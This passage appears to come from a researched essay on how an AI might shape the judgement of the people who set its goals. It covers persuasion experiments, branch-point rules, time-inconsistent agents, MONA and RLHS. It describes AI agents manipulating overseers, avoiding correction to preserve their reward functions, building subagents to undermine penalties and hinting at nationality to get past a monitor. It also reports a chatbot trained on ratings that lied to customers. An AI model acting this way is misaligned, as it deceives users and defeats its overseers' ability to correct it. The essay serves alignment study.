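The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the campaign and 21 points with the conversation. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

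The hidden campaign had little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments also had little effect on the people who received them, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but their views shifted no more. The hidden campaign's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation.

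An AI whose goal people are about to choose would be in a different position. They would probably ask it about the options, so it wouldn't have to wait for an opening. Suppose nine undecided people will choose between A and B by majority vote, each deciding independently, and the AI can score 10 under A and 100 under B as before. If it could move each person's choice as far as these experiments moved support for basic income, the results would be:

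| Influence before the branch point | Chance that each person chooses B | Chance that the majority does | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 55 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 51% | 52% | 57 |
| One open conversation each | 71% | 91% | 92 |

The vote magnifies the AI's influence, because it has to win over only five of the nine members. Real members would discuss the choice with each other, which could spread the AI's arguments or expose their weaknesses. They would also probably notice an open attempt to persuade them. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people were asked how much a chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated the openly persuasive one 1.55 standard deviations higher than one that discussed autumn. Members who noticed could discount what the AI told them or delay the vote.

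Designers might instead limit the total influence. Kanwal and Tran propose capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences in one step and setting a total budget for the whole period. The budget would stop a series of small shifts that each stay within the single-step cap.

Such a budget requires measuring small changes. Velez and colleagues surveyed between 2,328 and 2,668 people in each of seven weeks during the hidden campaign and detected no effect in any weekly survey. If an AI shifted people at that rate, its supervisors might not be able to tell whether it had used up its budget.

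### How long a change lasts

Most of the influence in these experiments faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

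More of the effect survives over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured social media. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Given these figures, a simple precaution would be to have off-branch people wait before they choose the goal. If the 21-point shift from an open conversation faded to 40% of its size after a month, each of the nine people would have about a 58% chance of choosing B, and the chance of a majority for B would be 70% instead of 91%. After ten months, with 14% of the shift left, the chance of a majority for B would be about 57%. The drawbacks are that people would have to leave the AI off for longer and that other events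 would affect their judgement in the meantime.

The precaution also depends on the AI's influence fading as it did in these experiments, most of which tested a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. An AI that knew about the waiting period would have reason to look for lasting changes, and some seem to last longer than shifts in opinion about a policy.

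*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study of 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI moderately increased intellectual humility, which is roughly a willingness to accept that one might be wrong. The effect was the same size two weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but it reports no evidence that they could make people more confident.

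Greater humility may help people choose a goal well. But if an AI made people less sure of A without arguing for B, it could turn a settled group into an undecided one, which other arguments might then sway more easily. A check for movement towards B could miss this initial loss of confidence in A.

### Opinions and considered values

The designs depend on what people want an AI to do in the long run, which is different from their opinion of a benefit payment. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closer by measuring moral judgements. It compared a chatbot that tried to change these judgements with a neutral one, using an index that rises as people move in the intended direction. The index was 0.107 higher with the persuasive chatbot immediately afterwards and 0.128 higher two weeks later. This suggests that changes in moral judgement can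 last beyond the conversation, but the study had only about fifty participants, and two weeks is a short period for testing a change in values.

People may hold their deepest values too firmly for a short conversation to change them. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans had settled views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But many people have thought even less about what a very capable AI should do over the next century than about basic income. If their views on this are still unformed, they may be easier to influence.

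The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested lost their advantage over trained debaters when they had to write at human speed, so they seem to have won by supplying more arguments rather than by understanding people unusually well. Even without that limit, they failed to win over about half of the people who started out opposed, whereas the essay in the A/B example makes every reader choose B. A more capable future AI might understand its readers well enough to write something closer to that essay, and a limit on message length would then offer much less protection.

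## A trigger at every step: which moment's people set the goal

An AI's early influence affects its goal only if it reaches the people whose judgement counts. With a single trigger, designers decide who those people are when they choose the branch point. If the trigger can fire at any step, each step has its own off-branch, where people have lived with the AI slightly longer than those in the previous branch. The designers then need a rule for choosing which branch's people set the goal.

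In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys her first request, it has to overrule what she wants now. If it instead aims to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries than by encouraging good habits, and she would end up content but still eating badly.

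### Four rules

Suppose the AI runs for 1,000 steps, and let $J_t$ be the judgement people would reach if the trigger fired at step $t$. The AI acts just after each draw, so $J_t$ depends on what it did before step $t$ but not on what it does later. As in the earlier example, the AI can score 10 under goal A and 100 under goal B, people are undecided, and its essay makes them choose B. The table shows what the AI gains by sending the essay at step 10.

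| Rule | The AI's goal | Gain from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| First branch | $J_1$ throughout | 0 |
| Current branch | $J_t$ at step $t$, replaced at the next step | None through $J_{10}$, but the essay changes $J_{11}$ |
| Last branch | $J_{1000}$ throughout | 45 |
| First firing | Whatever people would judge when the trigger first fires | Between 0 and 45, depending on how often it fires |

Under the first-branch rule, the AI never gains by changing the people who set its goal, because their world separates from its own before it acts. The other 999 draws make no difference. The rule has the same drawbacks as any design that branches before launch, since it relies on people who never met the AI. Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual reward function is a version of the rule in which those people can keep changing their minds.

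The last-branch rule gives the AI 999 steps to influence people. Because persuasion tends to fade, the AI would do best to send the essay shortly before the final draw. The rule is attractive because people learn as they go, so a late judgement should be better informed than an early one. But, like Bob's final ratings, it gives no weight to what people wanted before the AI changed them. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them and an answer can be written to win the rater over.

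### When the first firing decides

Under the first-firing rule, the chance of an early off-branch depends on how often the trigger fires. Let it fire with probability $p$ at each of $n$ steps. Given that it fires at all, the chance that it first does so after step $k$ is

$$\frac{(1-p)^k-(1-p)^n}{1-(1-p)^n}.$$

With 1,000 steps and $k=10$, the results are:

| Chance of firing at each step | Chance that a firing comes after step 10 | Chance that the AI survives ten steps | Gain from the essay |
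|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 99% | 44.3 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 90% | 40.7 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 35% | 15.7 |

If the trigger has a 0.001 chance of firing at each step, almost every off-branch contains at least ten steps of the AI's influence. A rarer trigger doesn't help, because if it fires, it is about equally likely to do so at any of the 1,000 steps, and 99% of those come after the tenth. A more common trigger does help, but the AI then rarely lasts long enough to be useful.

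Designers could avoid this trade-off by making the trigger more likely to fire early than late. If it fires with probability 1% at the first step and one in 100,000 at each later step, the AI survives the whole run about 98% of the time. About half of all firings happen at the first step, so the gain from the essay falls to about 22 points. Shifting more of the probability to the first step reduces the gain further, but also turns the rule into the first-branch rule.

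These figures also assume that the AI keeps using the odds it had at launch. But at step 10 it knows that the trigger hasn't fired yet, and each step without an event gives it information, as with the coins that Soares imagined in the discussion of *Stop button*. If it updates on this, it will expect any firing to come later, among people who have read its essay. The essay is then worth the full 45 points even if $p$ is 0.1. To prevent this, designers would have to make the AI keep giving weight to early firings that it knows didn't happen.

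### A goal that will change tomorrow

The current-branch rule looks more promising. The AI can't change today's goal by anything it does today, and the goal changes as people learn. Like the stepwise baseline for side effects, the rule resets at every step. But the AI can still influence tomorrow's goal, because the people who set it will have read the messages the AI sends today.

Whether this gives the AI a reason to influence them depends on how it values the future. It could add up each day's results as people judge them on that day. It would then gain by converting people to an easier goal, as the recommender did with Bob. Or it could judge the whole future by today's goal, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation ("RF" stands for reward function). At step $k$, the agent maximises

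$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\Theta_k$ is the reward function at step $k$, and $m$ is the last step. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals. Such an agent gains nothing from having an easier goal tomorrow, because it judges tomorrow's results by today's goal.

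However, the agent's plans may now conflict from one step to the next, which makes it time-inconsistent. In the example with rocks and diamonds, the agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If the user then corrects its reward function, it has to remove the rocks to make room for diamonds.

An agent that foresees such a conflict has a reason to prevent it. Suppose that today's off-branch people want A, and that the AI can earn one point a day towards whichever goal it is following. Ten days remain, and each night there is a 10% chance that people switch permanently to B. If the AI leaves them alone, it can expect to earn

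$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^9\approx 6.5$$

points towards A. If it instead spends the first day making sure that they never switch, it earns 9. So it tries to keep their views as they are, even if they would have had good reasons to change them. An AI under the last-branch rule would push people towards whichever goal was easier, while this one defends whatever they happen to want today.

If the AI doesn't know what today's people would choose, it may still send the essay. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and all the work will happen tomorrow. Let $r$ be the probability that tomorrow's people would make the same choice as today's. Without the essay, the expected value by today's standard is $55r$, because work towards the wrong goal has no value. With the essay, tomorrow's AI always pursues B, which is right half the time, so the expected value is 50. Sending the essay is therefore better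 whenever $r$ is below about 91%. The AI persuades people of B even though it is trying to serve today's people, because their later views are an unreliable guide to their present ones.

The AI could also influence its own future behaviour instead of people's. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) warns that such a system might constrain its future self to follow its present plan, and urges programmers to choose goals that stay consistent over time. The AI might use up its resources before its goal changes, or build another machine that keeps today's goal permanently. Designers who penalise an AI for changing the world face a similar problem. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent completely undermines any penalty that uses the stepwise baseline.

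Asking people again each day may not reveal how the system has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues note that periodic retraining may fail to undo reward lock-in, because the person may say they want things to stay as they are. If a system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, for example, he will say in the next survey that he still wants conspiracy content.

### Planning for the change or ignoring it

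Economists studied people with this problem long before AI researchers did. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) describes two kinds of planner that Robert Strotz distinguished in 1955. A pre-committer makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated planner can't or won't commit, so they choose a plan that will still look best at each later moment, because they would later abandon any other.

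An AI under the first-branch rule resembles the pre-committer because it keeps its original goal throughout. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agent whose goals do change. A *TI-considering* (time-inconsistency-considering) agent takes into account that its future self will follow a different goal, much as Strotz's sophisticated planner does. A *TI-ignoring* agent chooses each action as if it would keep its present goal and control all its future actions. When its goal changes, it follows the new one and plans as if that one were permanent too.

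In the gridworld, the TI-considering agent avoids the user, because a correction would make its future self collect diamonds instead of rocks. It also stays off the squares that alter its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on those squares, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, as its designers intended.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under the same three assumptions they make for the counterfactual reward function, the TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, and this result needs only two of those assumptions. It holds whether or not the reward function carries information about how the world works, because the agent plans as if it will never see later versions.

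These assumptions can fail in practice. If others can see an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might tamper with its reward function because the user's reaction would teach it something useful. People's opinions are especially hard to separate from the rest of the world, because what people want affects what they do. An AI might therefore change people's views to get their help with its current goal, even if it ignored how this would affect its later goal.

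Ignoring the change also makes the AI plan badly. In the ten-day example, suppose it can either earn one point towards A each day or work on a project that earns 15 points at the end of the tenth day. It chooses the project, because 15 is more than 10. But there is only a 39% chance that people will still want A on the tenth day, so the project is worth about 5.8 points on average, compared with 6.5 for the daily work. The other 61% of the time, the AI abandons the project unfinished.

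A TI-ignoring agent that cares about the long term therefore differs from an oracle that cares about only one episode. It still makes long plans, but on the false assumption that it will carry them out. Everitt and colleagues add that such agents don't prepare for several possible future goals, as uninfluenceable learners can, so they may take less care to avoid unwanted side effects. But they think a TI-ignoring agent may need a simpler algorithm, because it doesn't have to predict how its changing goal will affect its later behaviour.

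Training methods may favour one kind of agent without the designers intending it. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring agents, because it values each action as if the best possible actions will follow. Some forms of another method, SARSA, may produce TI-considering agents, because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes next.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed adding a corrective reward to the agent's score, which can make it behave similarly to a TI-ignoring agent. Under the current-branch rule, the agent would need such a reward at every step, each based on an estimate of what it could have scored under both goals.

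Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. If the whole purpose is to follow people's judgement, letting them change it seems more important. But although a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist their changes of mind, it doesn't check whether its own work caused them.

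### Judging before or after the event

Under the current-branch rule, today's people judge the AI's plans in *foresight*, before it carries them out. Under the last-branch rule, people judge in *hindsight*, after they have lived with the results. In the example from Christiano and colleagues, an advertisement eventually makes someone devote their time to making paperclips. That person can reject this future if the AI asks them beforehand, but five years later they think it was a great outcome.

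The training method *MONA* rewards each action separately, and the reward can include an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve each loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

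Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards the rewriting step for the later decision, and the model trained this way learned to hint at nationality through its tone. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one and nothing else, the model described the same finances more doubtfully. With MONA, nationality did not affect the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

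The researchers then tried a different kind of approval. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each rewritten application, and rewarded the rewriting based on the result. The model in training still optimised only one step at a time, but it again learned to hint at nationality because the frozen model responded to the hints. An approval signal can therefore bring back the problem if it depends on how someone or something reacts to the action.

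Relying on the overseer's foresight has weaknesses too. MONA discourages an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players at first took for a mistake. The agent also still has an incentive to convince its overseer that its current action will turn out well.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how this can go wrong in a simulated shop. Customers couldn't see the products' features, so they relied on a chatbot, which the researchers trained on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. The researchers also scored each customer's outcome, giving −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying something suitable at a good price. As training continued, the ratings rose while the customers' average score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot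 told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, though none did.

When the researchers showed customers a simulated outcome of their decision before asking for a rating, the chatbot became more truthful and the average score rose above zero. Another model simulated the outcomes, and the chatbot's claims did not affect whether a product was suitable, so the chatbot had much less to gain by exaggerating.

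This is good evidence that hindsight can correct mistaken predictions. But Liang and colleagues keep the customers' preferences fixed in their analysis, so someone who wanted an 8K screen still wants one when they open the box. If the chatbot could make them stop caring about screen resolution, they might be just as pleased with the wrong television, and feedback in hindsight would reward the chatbot for changing them. The *MONA* paper argues that future superhuman systems would be safer with feedback in foresight, combined with other methods for catching deception within a single step.

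Designers could also show people the predicted results of a plan before the AI carries it out, without letting the AI argue for the plan. People would then have some of the information that hindsight provides, but would judge the plan by their current values. That should work well for a television, but people may not understand the predicted results of a plan that affects the next thirty years.

Today's evaluators can then rely on hindsight without noticing. Suppose the prediction shows a society in 2060 with unfamiliar technology, customs and beliefs. The evaluators can't tell whether it is a good society, but everybody in it seems happy. If they approve it for that reason, they are relying on people whom the AI has had decades to influence. The same is true if the prediction consists mainly of reports by people living in 2060. The evaluators read these reports before the AI acts, but the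 opinions in them come from people who have already lived with the results.

### A chain of judges

Christiano and colleagues propose a way to reach the judgements of people far in the future without asking today's people to evaluate that future. Each person looks only a short way ahead and decides whom to trust next. Someone might compare two versions of themselves tomorrow, one if the AI locks the door tonight and one if it doesn't. If one version has missed a meal, the person might prefer the other. The chosen version then picks a delegate for the following day, and so on. The last delegate, who should understand much more than the first, judges what the AI should do now. Nobody can question these future people, so the AI has to predict their answers.

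Each link in the chain could also be a year. People in 2028 may be unable to judge life in 2060, but they could judge whether 2029 seems to be going well and whether they would trust the people living then. If so, the people of 2029 could do the same for 2030.

Like the current-branch rule, the chain lets people's goals develop as they learn. But the current-branch rule automatically replaces each day's judgement with the next day's, whereas in the chain the earlier people first decide whether they trust the later ones. Suppose the AI sent everyone its essay and they all chose B overnight. Under the current-branch rule, B would become the new goal. In the chain, the earlier people could look ahead, notice the sudden change, and delegate to versions of themselves who had never read the essay.

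The chain can also avoid time inconsistency if it always starts from the people at launch, because the AI's standard then stays the same. If designers restart the chain each day from the people who are alive and have lived with the AI, the AI's goal changes again, and a TI-considering agent would have a reason to influence the people who start tomorrow's chain.

Much of the AI's work in this proposal is to keep people safe and gather resources that they can use once they have decided what they want. Christiano and colleagues recognise that the AI might find it easier to make future people happy with a poor result than to earn money in a competitive economy. They therefore want someone from outside a possible world to judge it, so that manipulating the people in that world doesn't improve its evaluation. However, they acknowledge as a serious complication that the outside judge may want different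 things from anyone who lives there.

The process also depends on a long series of good decisions. If each yearly choice has an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that none of the fifty goes badly wrong is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Daily choices should be easier to make, but there would be 18,250 of them over the same fifty years, so each would have to be about 365 times less likely to go badly wrong to give the same overall chance.

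Christiano and colleagues compare this to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets from hand to hand. They argue that people already rely on something similar, because everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. This is a fair reply for ordinary mistakes, which may partly cancel out. But an AI trying to get people to choose B could shift them in the same direction at every step, as it did with the three messages that each moved a person by 10 points. The people at the start of the chain might object if they saw the total change, but they judge only the first part of it.
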